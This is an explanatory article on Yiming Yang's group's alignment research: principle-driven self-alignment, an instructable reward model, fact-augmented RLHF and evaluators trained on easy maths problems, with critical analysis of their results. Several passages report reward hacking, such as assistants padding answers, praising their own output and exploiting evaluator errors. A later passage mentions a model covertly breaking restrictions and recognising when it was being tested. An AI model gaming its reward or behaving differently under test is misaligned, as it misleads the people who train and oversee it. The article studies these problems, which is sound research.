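# Yiming Yang on self-alignment and easy-to-hard generalization beyond human supervision

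## Yiming Yang and the problem of supervising models beyond human ability

Yiming Yang is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Her group works on machine learning, much of it for text, and since 2023 part of its research has dealt with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Developers usually teach a language model to be helpful by showing it answers that people wrote and by asking people which of two answers is better. Yang and her co-authors have looked for substitutes for those people when their time costs too much or when the task is too hard for them to judge. Zhiqing Sun, then a doctoral student in the group, led most of the papers on this work.

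### From text classification to language models

Yang joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 1996 and holds a joint appointment in the Language Technologies Institute and the Machine Learning Department, according to her biography in *Keynotes* (2024), a page from SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval. Twelve years earlier, at Kyoto University, Yang, Nishida and Doshita wrote *Use of Heuristic Knowledge in Chinese Language Analysis* (1984), which used a set of "characteristic words" to identify fragments of a Chinese sentence's structure and so narrow the search in the full grammatical analysis that followed. Her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Yiming Yang 0002*, dates her Kyoto doctorate to 1996, as does CSAuthors' *Yiming Yang*. That date may be a mistake, since her publication record begins in 1984.

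Much of Yang's work in the 1990s and 2000s concerned text classification, in which a program learns from examples to sort documents into categories. With Jan Pedersen she compared methods for choosing which words such a program should use (1997). In 2004 she released RCV1, a collection of categorized news stories for testing classifiers, with David Lewis and others, and published the Enron corpus of company emails with Bryan Klimt. These classifiers usually learn from labels that people assign, so the cost and quality of human labels mattered in her field long before there were chatbots built on language models.

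Yang also co-authored two well-known language models of 2019. Transformer-XL could use text beyond a fixed-length window, and XLNet learned from raw text by predicting the words of a passage in varying orders. She joined the SIGIR Academy in 2023 for contributions at the intersection of machine learning and information retrieval.

*Learning to repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), which Yang co-authored, came close to the later alignment work. It left a language model unchanged and gave it a growing memory of mistakes that users had pointed out, together with their comments. A second model turned those general comments into specific edits of the output. Repairs brought gains of up to 30 points, while avoiding old mistakes on new examples brought gains of at most 7 points in a controlled setting. Every comment in the memory still came from a person, and the 2023 papers aimed to reduce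 that dependence.

Several of the group's papers from 2025 and 2026 are about agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps by running code or using other tools. *CO-Bench*, by Weiwei Sun, Shengyu Feng and colleagues, tests whether agents can find good algorithms for 36 real-world optimization problems. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can find the faults that stop other researchers from reproducing a published result. For supervision, it uses complaints that users had already posted on the code pages of 1,149 machine learning papers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a user's complaint for about 90% of the papers, without running any code. This standard is lenient, since one loosely matching problem per paper was enough, and the agents were less reliable at pointing to the exact fault.

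Yang's only known mention of alignment in her own words is in the abstract of her 2024 SIGIR keynote, which is mainly about how search systems represent words and documents. The abstract lists principle-driven self-alignment with minimal human supervision among her group's recent projects, alongside work on search and on models that refine their own output, but does not discuss risks from AI. No interview, essay or signed open letter by Yang on AI risk is known. The positions in the alignment papers are therefore those of their authors jointly.

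### How developers make an assistant

The starting point is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a range of requests and the model is trained further to imitate them.

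Writing good answers is slow, and comparing two answers is usually quicker. So in the next stage the model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual way to connect scores with choices is a formula for the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

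$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model, so the quantity to maximize is

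$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's answers $y$. The second measures how far the assistant $\pi$ has drifted from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that drift.

One reason for the penalty is that the reward model only approximates what people want. It learned from a limited set of comparisons and has errors. If annotators tended to pick the longer of two answers because longer answers were often more thorough, the reward model may give points for length itself, and the assistant will learn to pad its answers. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the answers do not improve. More training makes it worse, since the assistant keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overrates. Reward hacking also occurs when the reward model lacks the facts to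 judge an answer. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a model that answers questions about images, where a fluent description can earn a good score even though it mentions things that are not in the picture.

The formula above also assumes that a single score per answer can account for people's choices. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores reproduces that pattern. Self-Play Preference Optimization (ICLR 2025), a paper led by Yue Wu with Sun and Yang among the co-authors, drops the assumption. It treats alignment as a game in which a model's answers compete with one another and a preference model estimates which would win. The goal is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time.

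### Where human supervision runs out

All of these stages require human work. Good demonstrations take skill and time, and training a reward model takes a great many comparisons. Quality is a separate problem, because annotators get tired, disagree with one another and favour answers that sound confident. A developer can reduce both problems by spending money on more or better annotators and having them check each other.

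Human supervision helps much less once a task exceeds what people can judge. BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, says this happens when tasks are too complex for people to judge accurately at the scale that training requires. That can happen well before a system outperforms every human expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, considers questions that require deep knowledge of several fields. Even the best expert knows only one narrow area, so no single person can confirm that an answer is right. An expert can still give a weaker signal by ruling out an option. For example, a cardiologist may be able to tell that a case has nothing to do with the heart but not name the correct diagnosis. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (2025) considers systems far more capable than people. Its example of work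 that humans could not reliably supervise was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then still an unsolved problem in mathematics.

Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge scalable oversight. Much of their work aims to help people judge better, for instance by having one AI system criticize another's work so that a person can spot the errors. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a different approach, called weak-to-strong generalization. They assumed that the supervisor would be unreliable and studied how much a strong model could still learn from faulty labels.

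Researchers who cannot judge a model's answers cannot tell whether a supervision method worked, so experiments in this field use stand-ins for that situation. In "sandwiching", non-experts work on a task with the help of an AI system, and experts who know the right answers grade the result. Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human and a strong model in place of the superhuman system. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the model human supervision only on easy problems, then tested it on hard problems whose answers they had kept out of training. Each of these designs makes the outcome measurable but assumes that the stand-in resembles the real case.

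The easy-to-hard paper also contains the clearest statement of the premise behind the group's alignment work. Current methods rely on human demonstrations or judgments, but people cannot always provide useful ones for tasks beyond their expertise. The abilities a system learns this way would therefore be "upper-bounded by human capabilities".

This argument is stronger for demonstrations than for judgments. A model that only imitates human answers is unlikely to exceed the best of them, but people can often recognize a better answer than they could have written. Under RLHF the limit is therefore closer to what people can judge, which is often higher than what they can do. Sun and colleagues' method starts from the same observation, that evaluation is easier than generation. The argument also leaves out tasks that need no human judgment. A computer can check a formal proof, for example, whether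 or not any person could have written it. The limit matters most where no such check exists and where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks convincing.

### What the group put in the place of people

Each of the group's main methods automates a different part of human supervision. SELF-ALIGN (2023) replaces most of the human-written demonstrations with answers that the model itself writes under a short list of written principles. SALMON, from later the same year, does something similar for comparisons, training the reward model on a model's judgments of which answer better fits a given principle. The image work, LLaVA-RLHF, keeps human comparisons but gives the reward model facts, such as image captions, to check answers against. In the easy-to-hard paper, people supervise the easy problems, and a reward model trained on those problems then scores the hard ones. Self-Refine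 has a model criticize and revise its own draft in place of a human editor, and the group's later work on inference scaling studies how best to use extra computation when answering. People still keep some role throughout, whether writing the principles, labeling the easy problems or choosing the test used to measure success.

Yang shares credit for these papers with many other researchers. dblp lists Sun as first author of SELF-ALIGN, SALMON, LLaVA-RLHF and the easy-to-hard paper, which Longhui Yu of Peking University co-led. Aman Madaan led Self-Refine, which has more than a dozen authors, and Yangzhen Wu led the study of inference scaling. Yang was one of three equal senior authors on the easy-to-hard paper, with Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon and Chuang Gan of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Gan is also the last author of SELF-ALIGN and SALMON, a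 position that in computer science often goes to the senior researcher on a project, so it would be wrong to treat the self-alignment work as Yang's alone.

The easy-to-hard paper received support from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, which fund outside research on aligning systems more capable than people, and from a Microsoft initiative for foundation model research. Sun held a Google PhD Fellowship, and Welleck acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation and the nonprofit Convergent Research.

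## Written principles and added facts in place of human labels

OpenAI used about 77,000 human annotations to train InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues trained an assistant with fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. They applied their method, SELF-ALIGN, to Meta's base model LLaMA-65b and named the resulting assistant Dromedary.

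### How SELF-ALIGN works

The first stage produces the requests, starting from 195 seed prompts. Of these, 175 are ordinary tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and the base model adds new tasks in the same style. The other 20 describe types of question that a model with fixed knowledge is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events or legal matters. For each type, the model proposes topics, such as water, and then writes questions about them. The stage produced about 367,000 requests in total.

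In the second stage the base model answers the requests. Before each request it sees 16 principles and 5 examples, all written by the authors. Every example includes "internal thoughts", a passage between the question and the answer that works out which principles apply. In one, a user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The model's knowledge ends in 2021, so according to the thoughts, rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. The assistant then answers that it cannot predict who will be president, names Joe Biden as president when its knowledge ends, and suggests checking a current source. A base model tends to continue the pattern in front of it, so after five such examples it writes thoughts and an answer for each new request. The authors filtered out poor answers and kept about 259,000 request-answer pairs.

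They then fine-tuned the base model on these pairs, without the principles, examples or thoughts, in a stage they call "principle engraving". The model learns to answer as if the principles were still in its prompt, which frees about 1,700 tokens (pieces of words) for other text. On alignment tests, the fine-tuned model did better than the base model with the principles in its prompt.

However, its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. So in the last stage, "verbose cloning", the authors prompted this model to write at length, collected about 359,000 longer answers and trained the base model on them. The original answers were probably short in part because the authors had capped each answer in the second stage at 256 tokens, since the rules and examples took up so much of LLaMA's limited input. When they later moved to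 LLaMA-2, which accepts longer inputs, and improved the examples, they no longer needed the last stage.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, also trains a model with written principles, but applies them after the model has written an answer. The model criticizes the answer under one of the rules and revises it. In SELF-ALIGN, the model selects the relevant rules before it answers. According to Sun and colleagues, self-criticism only works in a model that has already been through RLHF, while SELF-ALIGN can start from a base model. However, all of SELF-ALIGN's rules must fit in the prompt together. Constitutional AI has no such limit, and Anthropic's assistant Claude already had at least 58 rules at the time.

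### How well Dromedary did

TruthfulQA tests whether a model states facts or repeats common falsehoods. Dromedary scored 69% on the multiple-choice version, ahead of GPT-4. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked Dromedary separately whether each option was true but took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report. When the models had to write their own answers, 61% of Dromedary's were both truthful and informative, compared with 53% for its base model and 84% for Vicuna, a smaller assistant trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

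In the HHH Eval, a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. Dromedary scored 0.85 before verbose cloning, against 0.77 for the base model and 0.87 for ChatGPT. Most of the gain was in harmlessness, which rose from 0.71 to 0.91, while honesty rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. A rule about admitting ignorance is harder to follow than one about refusing harmful requests, because the model must first recognize that it does not know, whereas a harmful request usually shows that the rule applies. Dromedary sometimes made up information in violation of its own principles.

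After verbose cloning, the overall score on the HHH Eval fell to 0.83. The authors call this loss the "verbose tax" and report it on several multiple-choice tests. The HHH Eval drop is weak evidence of the tax because it amounts to around four of only about 200 comparisons. The authors left for later the question of which of the 16 principles made a difference.

### A reward model that takes instructions

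SELF-ALIGN trains only by imitation. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added reinforcement learning, again trying to avoid new human comparisons. Developers using RLHF have to keep collecting comparisons because the assistant's answers change during training and the reward model becomes less reliable at judging them. Meta collected new comparisons every week for LLaMA-2-Chat. SALMON instead uses a reward model whose standards developers can change by editing its instructions.

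To train it, the researchers had their SELF-ALIGN assistant write two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts. The same assistant then judged which answer was better under each of ten principles, such as "concise", "ethical" and "specific". It made each judgment twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, because language models can favor an option for its position. The gap between the probabilities it gave the two options measured the strength of its preference.

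The reward model learns from these judgments with the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual choice in RLHF. With the principles $p$ written out as part of the input, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, p, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, p, y_{\text{worse}})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred, as in ordinary RLHF. The loss is 0.31 if the better answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so training raises the better answer's score relative to the other's. An ordinary reward model uses the same loss without $p$, so it learns a single fixed standard for a good answer.

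Each training example lists a few principles chosen at random, and the authors replaced some of them with their opposites. The principle with the largest gap between the two answers decides which one counts as better. In the authors' own example, the principles are Concise, Ethical and Specific, with Ethical reversed:

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | A's lead | A's lead after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
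| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (reversed) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

B scores two points higher on ethics, but the instructions now ask for the less ethical answer, so A leads by two points. Because this is the largest gap in the table, the reward model learns to score A higher. Without the reversal, it would have learned to prefer B. The same pair of answers can get opposite labels depending on how the rules are worded, which forces the reward model to take the rules into account. The authors found that the reversals also taught it to follow prohibitions.

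The procedure does not weigh principles against one another. If one answer is much more concise and the other slightly better on everything else, the concise one wins. The authors list conflicts between principles among the method's limitations.

### Three reward hacks and the rules against them

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored each answer under three principles drawn from a list of 14. In early runs, the assistant still learned three reward hacks. It gave general advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answer at the end, and taught too much, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a math problem. The authors added a rule against each habit to the reward model's instructions. The rule against self-praise was that the AI "should avoid commenting its own response". They did not have to retrain the reward model or collect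 new comparisons.

They tested the rule against self-praise on pairs of answers that people had already compared, after adding a sentence of self-praise designed to mislead the reward model. With ordinary helpfulness rules, the model's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 17.3%, far below chance. With the rule against self-praise, it was 89.8%, higher than on the unaltered answers, so the model was probably using the praise as a sign of the worse answer. The written rule strongly affected the scores, but the result doesn't show that the model had become a better judge of content.

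The reward model seems to have learned its susceptibility to self-praise from the assistant whose judgments supplied SALMON's training labels. In the same test, an earlier version of the reward model, trained only on existing preference data, scored 56.3% on the altered pairs, while the assistant scored about 20% when it acted as judge.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post, separates reward hacks that exploit an odd sequence of moves from simple habits that earn reward almost everywhere. It places the hacking seen in current frontier models in the second group. Self-praise also belongs there, since a model can add a sentence of it to any answer. To stop such a habit, developers have to change the reward. SALMON makes that easy, but someone still has to notice the habit. The SALMON team found all three habits by reading the assistant's answers, which would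 be much harder if the answers were wrong in ways that readers could not detect.

### Testing the claim of minimal supervision

The SALMON assistant, Dromedary-2, started from LLaMA-2-70b. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, it scored 7.37, against 6.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, Meta's assistant built on the same base model. Dromedary-2 had already reached 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so the improved version of SELF-ALIGN alone matched Meta's assistant, and SALMON added about half a point. LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval, also judged by GPT-4, where it beat a reference model 92.7% of the time, against 88.3% for Dromedary-2.

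Length may explain part of the MT-Bench gain. The authors added a bonus for longer answers to general questions, worth up to 5 points at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. That is very large unless the training code rescaled the scores, because a five-point lead in the Bradley–Terry formula means a preference of more than 99%. They justified the bonus by noting that users and well-aligned assistants tend to prefer longer answers. Their judge, GPT-4, is such an assistant, so they were rewarding a trait it was likely to favor. They left human evaluation to future work, as they had with Dromedary.

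The larger problem is the count of human labels. Sun and colleagues list 6 demonstrations and 0 preference annotations for Dromedary-2, compared with 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat. But they first trained Dromedary-2's reward model on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They added another 160,000 comparisons from Stanford's SHP dataset, which they call synthetic, although its labels are inferred from Reddit users' votes.

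The paper openly reports using this data, and the zero may reflect a counting convention. The figure for LLaMA-2-Chat covers the new comparisons that Meta collected but not the public datasets it also used, so the column may count only the data each project collected itself. By that count, zero is correct. It supports the claim that a developer can avoid collecting fresh preferences for each new model, which is useful and would save a good deal of money, but not the broader claim that the model was aligned "from scratch" with almost no human supervision.

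Tests in the SALMON paper suggest that the human preferences mattered. After training on the public datasets alone, the reward model matched people's preferences on 71.8% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness test. After the full SALMON training, with helpfulness rules, it matched them on 72.1%. The full training made the reward model responsive to written rules, but the model had nearly all of its accuracy on this test beforehand. Both figures may be inflated because the test comes from the same dataset as the human preferences used in training. The paper reports no version of Dromedary-2 trained without those preferences, which would have shown how much they contributed.

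The description "minimal supervision" fits SELF-ALIGN better, since Dromedary's requests came from the base model and its training used no human preferences. But the total of under 300 lines leaves out 910 short question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that taught the assistant to identify itself correctly. Dromedary-2 relied more on people even at this stage, because most of its requests came from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. SALMON still fits well with the aim of such methods as defined in a survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which is to minimize human intervention but not to remove people completely.

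### LLaVA-RLHF: giving the reward model facts

Principles give a reward model criteria for judging answers but no new knowledge. A rule that answers must be accurate is of little use if the reward model cannot identify which answer is accurate. SALMON gives this as one possible reason why Dromedary-2 still made things up, and suggests adding outside sources of facts.

In LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues did this for a model that answers questions about images. When asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, the original LLaVA model answered that it was a woman, although nobody was on the motorcycle. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, in which annotators chose the answer with fewer false claims about the image and considered helpfulness only if the answers tied. Ordinary RLHF on these comparisons did not solve the problem, because the reward model understood images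 as poorly as the model it was scoring.

The authors therefore gave the reward model extra text that the assistant did not see. For most images, this text was five captions written by people. If a caption mentions a parked motorcycle and no rider, the reward model can lower the score of an answer that describes a rider. The assistant also lost points for choosing a wrong option when the correct one was known. Longer answers lost points because they tended to contain more false claims, whereas SALMON gave them a bonus.

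On LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answer quality, the smaller version scored 86.3% of the level of a text-only GPT-4 after supervised fine-tuning, 93.4% after ordinary RLHF, and 94.1% after RLHF with the added facts. To measure false claims, the authors built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one written by a person and rates it from 0 to 6. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary RLHF both scored 1.8, and RLHF with the added facts scored 2.1. The added facts thus did little for general quality and modestly reduced false claims, as one would expect if the captions were working. However, the version with captions also included the penalty for wrong options, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The authors also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

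LLaVA-RLHF resembles scalable oversight in that it helps a weak judge by giving it better information, which only works where someone already has the facts. It is not self-alignment, because people supplied the comparisons and captions, the underlying language model was Vicuna, and GPT-4 had generated much of the training data.

### Later rules, rubrics and constitutions

SALMON's reward model stayed fixed while the assistant trained against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and judge them, so its judging improved along with its answers. After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B beat Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. One weakness is that the model's errors as a judge feed into its own training. Cao and colleagues note that training for helpfulness can make a model's confidence a poorer guide to its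 accuracy, which harms repeated self-improvement.

Other researchers made the written criteria more specific. SALMON drew its rules from one general list, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, gives each question its own checklist, which a language model drafts using a reference answer. A judge model then scores answers against the checklist during reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, this method scored about 30% higher in relative terms than asking the judge for a single overall rating. A checklist for one question is easier to apply than a general rule such as "be accurate", but writing it requires knowing what a good answer contains.

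AI companies now train on much longer written documents. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has used deliberative alignment since 2024. In OpenAI's method, a model reasons about safety rules in its prompt before it answers, and the company then trains a model on the results with the rules removed from the prompt. This is close to principle engraving, although Constitutional AI and earlier work on training prompts into models could equally have inspired it. The main difference is that OpenAI keeps the reasoning about the rules in the training data, while SELF-ALIGN deleted the "internal thoughts". In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used the method to train the o3 model on written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to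 0.4%. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which may account for some of the drop.

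## Evaluators trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

Written rules and image captions help a reward model only if someone already knows what a good answer contains. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* is about problems that nobody can yet solve. Sun and colleagues hypothesized that an evaluator, their term for a reward model, trained on easier problems of the same kind would handle the hard ones better than a generator trained on the same easy problems.

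### The easy and the hard problems

The authors tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The models could learn from the solutions and answers to the easy problems (levels 1 to 3), but got only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). The authors held back 500 problems from all five levels, known as MATH500, for the final test. Generators and evaluators started from Llemma, a base model for mathematics, with either 7 billion or 34 billion parameters (7b and 34b).

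AI models wrote the solutions, although the paper describes the supervision as human. MATH includes solutions written by people, but these skip steps and are hard for a model to imitate, so the researchers used two other collections. In PRM800K, a base version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people marked each step as right or wrong. In MetaMath, ChatGPT wrote the solutions, and the step labels came from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that rates a step by how often a model continuing from it reaches the known answer. People therefore judged the reasoning only in the PRM800K experiments. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were better at mathematics than Llemma, so part of the results may reflect a weak model learning from stronger ones.

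In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong generalization, the labels cover the hard task but are faulty, as when people grade hard work badly. Sun and colleagues instead assume reliable labels that stop at level 3, as when people grade only what they understand. Their setup requires supervisors to know where their understanding ends, which they often don't.

In another study from early 2024, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. They trained the models to answer questions, not to evaluate answers, and their tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge.

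Sun and colleagues started from earlier evidence that generators trained on easy tasks often fail on hard ones, but their own generators did not fit this pattern well. After fine-tuning on only the easy MetaMath problems, the 7b model solved 14.9% of the hard test problems, against 13.7% after fine-tuning on all levels. With PRM800K, fine-tuning on all levels was only 0.8 points better overall at both model sizes. The largest gap was 3.2 points, for the 34b model on MetaMath. Hard problems remained hard for all these models, but leaving them out of the training data made little difference to their accuracy.

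### How an evaluator picks an answer

The authors compared three evaluators. The outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether the final answer is right, and the process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on each step. The OPRM, a combined model, learns from both kinds of data. The table gives the accuracy of the 7B versions on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong cases, so guessing would score 50%.

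| Evaluator | Judging single steps | Judging whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| PRM | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| OPRM | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The OPRM was also the best at choosing among solutions when trained on PRM800K. On MetaMath the combination had no clear benefit, probably because Math-Shepherd's step labels already come from final answers.

The ORM's outputs agreed more with the PRM's than with the correctness of the final answers. It had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. This may be why evaluators can work on harder problems. The same rules determine whether a step, such as dividing both sides of an equation by 3, is valid at level 1 and at level 5, and hard problems mostly need more steps or less obvious ones.

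An evaluator that scores steps gives each one a probability of being correct. To get a score for the whole solution, the authors multiplied these probabilities or took the lowest, so that one doubtful step is enough to pull a solution down. They then used the scores in two ways. Best-of-n keeps the single solution with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

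$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of solution $i$, $r_i$ is its score, and the bracket is 1 if the solution's answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose five solutions give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, with scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. Majority voting ignores the scores and picks 12. Weighted voting picks 15 because its scores add up to 1.3, compared with 0.5 for 12.

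Best-of-n would also pick 15 here, but it is more sensitive to the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator had wrongly given the first solution 0.8, best-of-n would choose 12, while weighted voting would still choose 15, by 1.3 to 1.1. Weighted voting did better in the experiments. The authors suspect that best-of-n suffers from a form of reward hacking, which becomes more likely as it searches more solutions.

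One of the paper's examples is a level 5 problem about finding the length of a hallway. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel down the hallway, so the correct answer is 10 meters. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 meters and only 99 gave 10. In the sample solution printed for 36 meters, the model mixed up hours and seconds, and the evaluator gave it a score close to zero. The evaluator's scores added up to 23.7 for 10 meters and 11.3 for 36, so weighted voting chose the correct answer.

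### What re-ranking achieved

With weighted voting over 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, the 34b model reached 52.5% on MATH500. Easy-trained generators of the same size reached at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 solutions. Weighted voting also did better when both methods used the same number of solutions. A 7b evaluator could improve a 34b generator, which is encouraging for supervising strong models with weaker ones. Transfer was best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

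The lead over majority voting was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on levels 1 to 3, though the paper shows this only as curves. The authors conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. But majority voting already solves many of the easy problems, so an evaluator has more room to help on the hard ones. A fairer test would compare evaluators trained on easy problems with evaluators trained on all levels, as the authors did for generators, but their re-ranking experiments use only evaluators trained on easy problems.

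They repeated the experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems, with Code Llama models and an ORM trained only on the introductory problems. Using the ORM to choose among 16 sampled programs raised the 34b model's success rate on interview-level problems to 10.7%, from 6.0% when taking its single most likely program. On the 100 competition problems, it solved three instead of one. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of the interview problems and 8% of the competition problems, so the evaluator missed many correct programs. No evaluator can select a correct solution if the generator never produces one, which still happened on many level 5 problems in MATH.

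### Taking apart the reinforcement learning result

The authors also used the evaluator as a reward model to improve the generator itself. They trained the 7B generator with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on questions of all difficulty levels. The evaluator provided rewards on every problem, while correct final answers earned rewards only on easy ones. With MetaMath data, overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, one of the paper's main results.

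Most of that gain came from easy problems. The reported percentages fit a test set of 238 easy and 262 hard problems exactly, which makes it possible to count the problems solved:

| Data | Training of the 7b generator | Easy (of 238) | Hard (of 262) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | Fine-tuning on easy problems | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
| MetaMath | + PPO on easy problems, known answers only | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
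| MetaMath | + PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| PRM800K | Fine-tuning on easy problems | 67 | 32 | 19.8% |
| PRM800K | + PPO on easy problems, known answers only | 100 | 37 | 27.4% |
| PRM800K | + PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 108 | 39 | 29.4% |

With MetaMath, the full method solved 23 more easy problems than fine-tuning but only 3 more hard ones, which raised the hard score from 14.9% to 16.0%. With PRM800K, it solved 41 more easy problems and 7 more hard ones. The standard error of a score of about 40 out of 262 is roughly six problems, so the gain of three could easily be chance, and the gain of seven is not much stronger evidence. Ordinary PPO on easy problems, without the evaluator, accounts for part of both gains on hard problems. Adding the evaluator and the hard questions led to two more hard problems being solved in each case.

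Results with DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two solutions, raise further doubts about the value of the hard questions. DPO with the evaluator on easy MetaMath problems alone also reached 34.0% and solved the same number of hard problems, 42. Adding the hard questions lowered that number to 28. The paper also gives two overall scores for the MetaMath generator before reinforcement learning, 28.8% and 30.0%. If the higher one is right, the headline gain shrinks from 5.2 points to 4.

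The authors stress that their method beat models trained on all levels, including the previous best result of 33.0%, though one percentage point is only five problems. It also beat PPO trained with the correct answers to all problems, which reached 31.2%. But PPO did better when it had the answers to easy problems alone, so hard problems may have been poor training material for a model this weak. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cog-DRIFT* that if every attempt at a problem fails, all attempts earn the same reward of zero and the model learns nothing. They rewrote such problems as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, and training on these raised accuracy on the original problems by about 9 to 10 points. Their method needs the correct answers, so it still depends on human supervision.

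Sun and colleagues also made limited use of the answers to hard problems in their own method. They decided when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn from all five levels, which someone working on unsolved problems could not do.

### Later tests of generators

Several later studies have trained generators at one level of difficulty and tested them at another. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by the results of thousands of language models instead of human ratings. They used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

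$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ the question's difficulty, and the model has an even chance of answering correctly when the two are equal. The researchers divided each of six test sets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. The benefit of fine-tuning shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

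Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, often poorly predict which problems are hard for models. MATH's levels seem more useful, since Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned 7b model solved 44% of the easy problems and 15% of the hard ones. But the easy and hard groups are both broad, and some transfer from level 3 to level 4 would be expected even if there were little to level 5.

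Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, they trained separate models on each of MATH's five difficulty levels. Models trained on hard levels also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy levels struggled with hard ones. Their average scores across all levels were nearly identical, which hid this difference. An overall score such as 34.0% can hide the same kind of difference.

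Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, got a result closer to the original paper's. They gave small Qwen models planning tasks, such as finding the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps when some can run in parallel. Training on simple plans also improved performance on complex ones with every method except plain fine-tuning on answers.

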